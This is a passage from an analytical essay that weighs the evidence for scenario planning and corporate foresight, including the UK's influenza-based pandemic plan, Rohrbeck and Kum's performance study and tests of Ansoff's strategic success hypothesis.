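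Totin and colleagues (2018), in *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, evaluated workshops on climate policy in Mali. Gökmen reports that participants felt their views had been heard, understood complexity better and could connect their present behaviour with the future. One said they had stopped thinking in silos. Participants exchanged ideas and organised later events together, and some changes were still visible a year later, although some new contacts had lapsed. But the researchers found no evidence that the workshops had affected policy.

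These results are plausible together because a person can learn something in two days and call a new contact the next week, but a ministry needs money, legal powers and political support to change a policy. One year may also have been too short for policy to change. Even so, the study suggests that participants' enthusiasm is not a reliable sign that an institution will act.

The contacts may not depend on scenarios either. Any two-day workshop for officials, farmers and scientists will introduce some of them to each other. In another project that Gökmen reviews, one participant said few relationships had formed because most people already knew each other and had little time.

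In a company, what individuals learn also has to reach the people who make decisions. In a doctoral thesis, Balarezo studied learning in one corporation's scenario process and found cognitive and social barriers to passing it between levels of the hierarchy. Wack had a similar experience in 1972, when top management took his scenarios seriously but most managers below them carried on as before.

In a 2023 article, John Oliver, who has trained media executives in scenario planning since 2006, proposes a simpler standard. He would judge a project by whether the organisation puts its results into practice, and worry less about theory. He calls the existing evidence of implementation tenuous. His standard is better than asking whether people enjoyed the workshop, but a bad decision can also meet it, as Shell's did when it acted on a scenario and bought half of a nuclear reactor business.

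### Which parts of a workshop matter

Most evaluators compare people before and after a workshop without asking which part of it made the difference. Frith and Tapinos (2020) tried to find out in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*. Realist synthesis is a way of reviewing evidence about social programmes by looking for mechanisms (the reasons people respond as they do) and contexts (the conditions under which a mechanism works). The standard example is a security camera in a car park, which might reduce theft because thieves fear being caught or because it reminds drivers to lock their cars. If the camera works only through fear, it will stop working once thieves learn that nobody watches the screens.

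Frith and Tapinos took the change in participants' mental models as their outcome. They began with four works that list what scenario planning is supposed to achieve, then searched more widely. Frith, an internal consultant in England's National Health Service, also ran three scenario workshops there, kept notes and surveyed the participants. The pair identified eight contexts and fifteen mechanisms.

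| Contexts that help | Some of the mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Participants feel uncertain about the future | They have to state their assumptions aloud |
| The organisation likes to learn | They hear how colleagues see the same problem |
| Senior leaders support the work | They analyse the causes of change in detail |
| There is enough time | They see several contrasting futures |
| People can safely disagree | They remember the stories |
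| The work continues after one event | Knowledgeable outsiders challenge them |
| The group is diverse | They help to build the scenarios |
| Participants have suitable personalities | They see what each future would mean for their decisions |

The evidence for these items is uneven. What happened at Beta Co supports the two about leaders and safety, because the chief executive made frank discussion harder. Several case studies and experiments suggest that people should build their own scenarios. But Frith and Tapinos found no further support for the ideas that participants need to feel uncertain or that the work has to continue, although Wack's followers insist that the work must continue.

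Participants in one of the health service workshops disliked the two-by-two grid and said, unprompted, that they would rather have worked forward from the present than backward from an imaginary future. In another, two outside experts, one on artificial intelligence and one on public attitudes, seemed to have more influence than a summary of written research. A third group used scenarios written by a consultancy and did not think they would have gained more from writing their own, but they had no basis for comparison. One exercise probably achieved little because its managers saw it partly as a way to get their plans approved, at a time when their organisation was unstable.

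Frith and Tapinos say that only a small minority of their mechanisms are specific to scenarios. These are memorable stories, the contrast between futures, the exploration of consequences and the conjunction fallacy, which makes a detailed story seem more likely. Others, such as stating assumptions and arguing with outsiders, can also happen in an ordinary strategy meeting. If most of the benefit comes from good conversation, a manager could get it without paying for scenarios.

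The researchers present their list of hypotheses as a "programme theory" for others to refine. They asked how scenario planning works, not whether it does, and much of their evidence consists of practitioners' explanations of their own success. Eight contexts, each present or absent, give 256 possible combinations, so almost any result of three workshops could be explained afterwards. For example, a consultant can always attribute a project's failure to a lack of time or leadership. Researchers could test the items one at a time, for example by inviting outsiders to a randomly chosen half of a series of similar workshops. That would also answer whether outsiders would have made the European bank's directors think about American mortgages, which the bank's workshop left open.

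### Scenarios in government

A company usually has one board that can decide to act on a scenario. In government, several ministries may share responsibility for the same problem, and each has its own budget and lobby groups. Ministers also face an election long before acting on a thirty-year scenario can produce benefits.

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) is still one of the fullest reviews of what scenarios achieve in the public sector. Robert Lempert of RAND and three colleagues reviewed 52 works for the agency and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made about scenarios. They found no study that had checked whether organisations that tested their strategies against scenarios later did better when conditions changed. This is a serious gap because robustness to such changes is the main practical benefit claimed for the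 method.

The reviewers concluded that scenarios influence government mostly indirectly, by helping the officials who take part in building them to become more aware of a problem, learn from past experience and reconsider their assumptions. The published report has less influence. In one of the works they reviewed, practitioners and policymakers looked back together at foresight exercises and found them of limited relevance to practical decisions. Another work compared four exercises on global change and found that the main users of climate scenarios were other analysts, who used them as inputs to further models.

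Scenarios could plausibly have an indirect influence by changing the people who build them, but this is hard to verify because the evidence again consists largely of what those people say. The influence can also be lost when they change jobs. An official who spent six months on a scenario may be in another department by the time the crisis comes, and the successor has only the report.

In a stronger evaluation, RAND researchers held workshops with the managers, technical staff and elected officials of a water agency in southern California. They tracked participants' understanding of climate change and their preferred responses to it, both of which changed. This at least connects a scenario with a particular choice by the people who have to make it, although it does not show that the new choice was better.

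The European Environment Agency also collected evidence on how scenario studies handle surprises. An American commission on national security, which warned before 2001 of a major terrorist attack, had examined 20 earlier scenario studies and found that all tended to extend current concerns. In a separate review of 22 studies, only half included a discontinuity, or break with the past. Teams that worked by intuition produced nearly all of these, and none of the studies based on computer models included one. This partly supports Wack's preference for judgement over calculation.

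Lempert and his colleagues suggested that watchdogs should check whether officials had tested their plans against enough futures, and that Lempert's own method of scenario discovery could make such checks systematic. He had an obvious interest in that recommendation, but an outside check is a sound idea because an official who has staked a career on a plan has little reason to look for futures in which it would fail.

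### Britain's influenza plan

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, *Resilience and preparedness* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

British planners used a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. For pandemic influenza, they assumed that half of the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 66 million, that is

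66 million × 0.5 × 0.025 ≈ 825,000 deaths.

By contrast, the 2017 public risk register estimated that a new infectious disease would cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Planners had anticipated deaths on that scale, but only from influenza, for which the country had a stockpile of antiviral drugs. They had expected new diseases to cause small outbreaks that hospitals could contain.

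The Inquiry criticised the strategy for focusing on coping with a pandemic's effects and giving too little thought to preventing its spread or to the economic and social harm the response could cause. It recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case.

The planners used the word "scenario" but planned for only one. Influenza was a reasonable forecast, because it had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred years, while SARS, the best-known new coronavirus, had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide before health officials stopped it. The mistake was to build the whole plan on the most likely disease. A second scenario, with a virus that spread before people felt ill and did not respond to the stockpiled drugs, would have shown how much of the plan depended on influenza.

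It is less certain that the government would have acted on such a scenario. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, all of which mattered in 2020. The Inquiry found that the authorities had not learned enough from past exercises and outbreaks. The United States was also badly prepared, although its National Intelligence Council had warned in 2008 of a pandemic caused by a new respiratory disease. After a real outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea expanded its capacity for testing and contact tracing, which it used in the first weeks of Covid-19.

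## Surveys linking foresight to company performance

Thousands of companies publish accounts every year, so researchers can ask managers whether they use scenarios or scan for weak signals, then check whether the companies that do are more profitable. Governments face too few emergencies for a similar statistical comparison of their planning methods.

### Scenario users and their profits

In *Does scenario planning affect performance?* (2001), Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied one sample of British water companies and another of IT consultancies. Phadnis and colleagues report that the study linked scenario planning with faster growth, a higher return on capital and higher profitability, but also with worse customer service. These results are compatible, since a company can raise its profits by spending less on its customers, but nothing in Wack's theory predicts worse service. The three researchers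 called their studies exploratory.

Phadnis and colleagues point out that the design does not rule out reverse causation, in which success leads to planning. Profitable companies can afford planners, and their managers have time for workshops. Suppose that scenarios have no effect on profits, and that of 100 companies, 50 are strong and earn 15% on their capital while 50 are weak and earn 5%. If the strong companies use scenarios more often, scenario users will still earn more on average than non-users.

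| | Use scenarios | Do not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong companies (earn 15%) | 30 | 20 |
| Weak companies (earn 5%) | 10 | 40 |
| Average return | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Companies that use scenarios could earn 50% more than those that don't, even if the scenarios did nothing, because strong companies may be more likely to use them. Following the companies for ten years would not remove this bias if the strong ones stayed strong. The bias can also make scenarios look harmful, since some companies take them up only when they are in trouble, as many did after the oil shocks. Researchers at least have to compare companies that were doing equally well before some of them started using scenarios.

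### Matching foresight to need

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, measured companies' foresight in 2008 and their results in 2015. Like Ansoff, they thought that companies in quiet surroundings need less foresight, so they compared what each company had with what it needed:

1. A manager at each company answered 35 questions about its foresight practices. These covered noticing change, working out what it means (for example, with scenarios) and trying out responses. The researchers turned the average for each activity into a level from 1 to 4, and the lowest of the three levels became the company's "maturity".
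2. The manager also answered ten questions about how complex and how volatile the company's surroundings were. The higher of these two levels became its "need".
3. The researchers called a company "vigilant" if maturity equalled need, "neurotic" if maturity was higher, "vulnerable" if it was one level too low, and "in danger" if it was two or more levels too low.

For example, a company might reach level 4 at noticing change and level 3 at interpreting it, but only level 2 at trying out responses, so its maturity is 2. If its surroundings are simple (level 1) but very volatile (level 4), its need is 4 and it is in danger.

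Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 European multinationals with revenues above €100 million, and 135 took part. They excluded 52 for incomplete or inconsistent answers, leaving 83. They found profit figures for 70 of these, and only 42 were listed on a stock exchange and had a market value to track. In a keynote talk, Rohrbeck (2018) presented the results for each group under the heading "Future preparedness pays".

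| Group | Share of the 83 companies | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 36% | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | 48%, with "in danger" | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | 48%, with "vulnerable" | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | 16% | 10% | −6% |
| Average | | 12% | 25% |

### Where 33% and 200% come from

Consultants often cite this study as showing that prepared companies are 33% more profitable and grow 200% more in market value. Both figures are arithmetically correct but easy to misread. The 33% is a relative difference, since vigilant companies earned 16% and the average was 12%, a gap of four percentage points. That average includes the vigilant companies, so their lead over the other groups is larger, at six or seven points.

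The 200% compares growth rates of 75% and 25%, since (75 − 25) ÷ 25 = 200%. If two companies were each worth €1 billion in 2008, one that grew like the average vigilant company would be worth €1.75 billion in 2015, and one that grew like the overall average would be worth €1.25 billion. The first would be worth 40% more. Futures Platform's *The ROI of Strategic Foresight*, a blog post by a company that sells foresight software, restates the growth comparison as "200% higher market capitalisation" and says that the researchers tracked all 83 companies to 2015.

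### How far to trust the premiums

Rohrbeck and Kum's study is the best of its kind, mainly because they checked for the simplest form of reverse causation. In 2008, the most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable ones, the opposite of what we would expect if profits led companies to invest in foresight. Among companies in the top fifth of their industries by 2015, the researchers had classed 63% as vigilant in 2008, compared with 24% of those in the bottom fifth.

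These percentages come from small groups. The paper lists ten vigilant companies in the top fifth, which implies that this group had 16 members. If the bottom fifth had 17 members, four of them were vigilant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers made several such comparisons. They ran no statistical test and treated any difference above 15% as significant.

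The averages are less reliable, since the paper gives no margins of error for them. If 36% of the listed companies were vigilant, as in the full sample, there were about 15 of them. If one had grown sixfold, the other 14 would have averaged 45% growth instead of 75%. The paper also does not describe adjusting these averages for industry, and it measures profit before interest, tax and depreciation. By that measure, telecom companies commonly earn 30% of their revenue and many retailers less than 10%, so a few extra telecom companies among the vigilant could account for much of the profit premium. The mix of industries does not affect the rankings within each industry.

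Rohrbeck and Kum also tracked how companies moved up and down these rankings. About 40% of the vigilant companies rose and only one fell, while 9% of the others rose. But the vigilant companies had tended to start lower, which gave them more room to rise, and companies often recover from an unusually bad year whatever their managers do. Such a recovery alone would only bring them back to the average, though, and by 2015 the vigilant companies were above it.

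A bigger problem is that the four groups differ in their surroundings as well as in their foresight. A company can be in danger only if its need is at level 3 or 4, while one with the lowest need can only be vigilant or neurotic. If volatile surroundings reduce profits, the companies in danger will do worse even if foresight is useless. The financial crisis adds to this problem. It was reaching its height in autumn 2008, when managers reported how strongly financial markets and the world economy affected their company. A company that the crisis had hit hard would have reported a high need, and might still have been recovering in 2015. Rohrbeck and Kum could separate the effect of foresight from that of surroundings by comparing companies with the same need but different maturity.

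The study also does not compare companies that use foresight with those that don't, because Rohrbeck and Kum looked for companies that already practised it. They do not explain why 13 of the 83 companies had no profit figures. Some may have been privately owned, but others may have gone bankrupt or been bought. Leaving out companies that failed would make the study understate the value of foresight if most of them were unprepared, or overstate it if most were well prepared.

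Rohrbeck and Kum added short case histories, but only of companies that fitted their prediction. One company, a supplier of graphite electrodes, had paid little attention to future technologies and lost much of its market share when its main product became a commodity. A case history of a vigilant company that declined anyway would have been at least as informative.

Both researchers had a professional interest in the result. Kum was a manager at the consultancy Deloitte, where he had led a service in digital strategy. Rohrbeck had worked on foresight at Deutsche Telekom, and his own consultancy, Rohrbeck Heger, sells scenario-based strategy work to help customers become "future prepared", the quality he and Kum say they measured. In an article from the business school EDHEC, Rohrbeck says that the study "clearly demonstrates" that companies benefit from preparing for the future. In the paper,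 he and Kum are more careful about their small samples, and recommend repeating the study with more companies and allowing for research spending, past performance and ownership.

### Ansoff's study of acquisitions

Ansoff's evidence is older, and the earliest of it concerns planning in general. In 1970, five years before his article on weak signals, he and several colleagues published *Does planning pay?*, a study of acquisitions by American companies. According to Thinkers50's summary, the study found that between 1948 and 1968, acquisitions that followed an explicit strategy did considerably better than opportunistic ones.

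Armstrong (1982), in *The value of formal planning for strategic decisions*, included this study in a review of all the published field research he could find. He rated it in the better half, partly because it was one of only two with before-and-after measurements. But the study relied on a questionnaire, and managers are probably more likely to remember an acquisition as part of a plan if it succeeded. Companies with a clear strategy may also have had better managers, who would have chosen good acquisitions without a written plan.

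Armstrong's review of 12 studies included 15 comparisons between formal and informal planners. The formal planners did better in ten, worse in two and about the same in three. In five of the studies, the researchers used profits from before they sorted companies into planners and non-planners, so reverse causation was a serious possibility. Formal planners still did better in six of the seven comparisons from the other studies, and about the same in the seventh.

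Armstrong strongly criticised the studies' methods. The studies averaged 1.5 out of 6 for research quality, none assigned planning at random, and most did not describe what the planners had done. But the better studies were more favourable to planning than the worse ones, and he would have expected the opposite if poor methods had produced the benefit.

Armstrong also found some support for Ansoff's belief that planning matters most in turbulent environments. Formal planning did better in all five comparisons where companies faced large changes, but in only five of the other ten. A split this favourable would occur by chance about 8% of the time. At a strategy conference in 1981, he asked participants when formal planning was most useful. Of the 14 who mentioned change in the environment, 11 thought planning was less suitable when change was rapid.

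### What the meta-analyses add

*Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (Boyd, 1991) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies to get a more precise estimate. It covered 29 samples with 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, along with extensive measurement problems. *Strategic Planning Improves Manufacturing Performance* (Armstrong, 1991) reviewed 28 studies and reached a favourable conclusion about planning, although an earlier review by Greenley had found that nobody had shown planning to be useful to manufacturers. George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies, and found a moderate positive relationship between planning and performance.

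Miller and Cardinal's 1994 meta-analysis found that planning and profits were more closely correlated in turbulent environments, as Ansoff would have predicted. Prevos (2022), in *Strategic Management and Serendipity*, objects that the data left out companies destroyed by turbulence. If planners in turbulent industries took bigger risks, and the losers went out of business, data from the survivors would overstate the benefits of planning.

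Companies that plan formally therefore probably perform a little better on average, whatever the reason. This is weak support for Wack and Ansoff, because the studies cover many kinds of formal planning, including the extrapolation that both men blamed for companies' failures. An oil company with a detailed six-year forecast in 1972 would have counted as a formal planner. There are too few studies of scenario planning and profits for a similar meta-analysis.

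### The strategic success hypothesis

Ansoff's later research tested his idea that companies profit most when their strategy and management both match the turbulence around them, known as the strategic success hypothesis. Researchers can rate turbulence, the strategy's aggressiveness (how boldly it breaks with past products and markets) and the management's responsiveness from 1 to 5 and calculate two gaps,

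strategy gap = |turbulence − aggressiveness|

capability gap = |turbulence − responsiveness|,

then check whether profits fall as the gaps grow. A company at turbulence level 4 with an aggressiveness of 3 and a responsiveness of 2 has a strategy gap of 1 and a capability gap of 2. A company at level 2 with an aggressiveness of 4 has a strategy gap of 2.

Ansoff and his graduate students spent 11 years testing this hypothesis. Thinkers50 says that they studied more than 500 firms in seven countries, including Japan, Algeria and Ethiopia, and that the results strongly supported it. Puyt and colleagues put the number of firms at 420. SysCoI's *H. Igor Ansoff* (2019) reproduces a statement by his supporters that more than 45 doctorates have verified his approach.

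These tests cover a wide range of economies, but most were not independent. The students worked with Ansoff, who proposed the hypothesis and turned it into a diagnostic tool for his consulting practice. If all 45 doctorates were separate tests, it would be suspicious for all of them to succeed. Even if Ansoff was right and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about nine should have failed. The supporters mention no failures in their statement.

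Managers' ratings can also create the pattern, because a manager whose company is doing well will tend to describe its strategy as suited to the times. The problem with Rohrbeck and Kum's groups applies here too. If most companies have an aggressiveness of about 3, those at turbulence level 5 will have the largest gaps, and they may earn less simply because their industries are difficult.

Independent researchers could have settled some of these doubts, but according to Moussetis's *Ansoff revisited* (2011), academics largely overlooked Ansoff's post-1990 work, which contains his empirical findings. Rohrbeck and Kum's study comes closest to an independent test. Like Ansoff, they compared a company's capability with its surroundings, but they used other researchers' scales. The companies they classed as neurotic, which had more foresight than they needed, did badly, as Ansoff would have expected.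 But there were only about 13 of these companies, and not all of them were publicly traded.

Hristova (2025) tested the theory more recently, using two rounds of data on Bulgarian companies. In both rounds, companies whose strategy and capability matched their environment performed better. The study appeared in an issue of *Strategic Change* devoted to Ansoff's legacy. Puyt and Antoniou (2026), in *Perspectives in Strategy*, describe themselves as the issue's guest editors, and Antoniou had co-written a 1993 paper with Ansoff that presented "empirical proof" of the theory. The Bulgarian result may still be right, but a replication by sceptics would be more convincing.

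Puyt and Antoniou interviewed the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, Ansoff's best-known critic, who thinks that strategies often grow out of daily work. His favourite example is IKEA, where a worker took the legs off a table to fit it into his car and somebody realised that customers would have to do the same. A company that finds a good strategy this way could match its environment without ever rating how turbulent that environment is. So the strategic success hypothesis could be true even if Ansoff's procedures don't help companies reach the match.

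### An experiment with companies

Random assignment would remove reverse causation. Researchers could recruit companies that all want a scenario programme, then give it to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the rest five years later. Apart from chance, strong and weak companies would be equally common in both groups, so any lasting difference in profits would come from the programme.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose profitability varies between companies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the programme adds four points, as much as Rohrbeck and Kum's premium over the average. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each half needs about

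16 × (10 ÷ 4)² = 100 companies.

If the programme adds only two points, each half needs 400 companies. Comparing each company with its own earlier profits could reduce that number, but Rohrbeck and Kum had only 70 companies across four groups.

Companies have agreed to similar experiments. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues gave free management consulting to a random selection of Indian textile plants, and reported in 2013 that productivity rose 17% in the first year. Scenario planning would be harder to test, because its benefits may appear only after a shock, and companies on the waiting list could hire their own consultants while they wait. Researchers could get earlier results by also recording which investments each company starts, postpones or cancels, and what it costs to reverse them.
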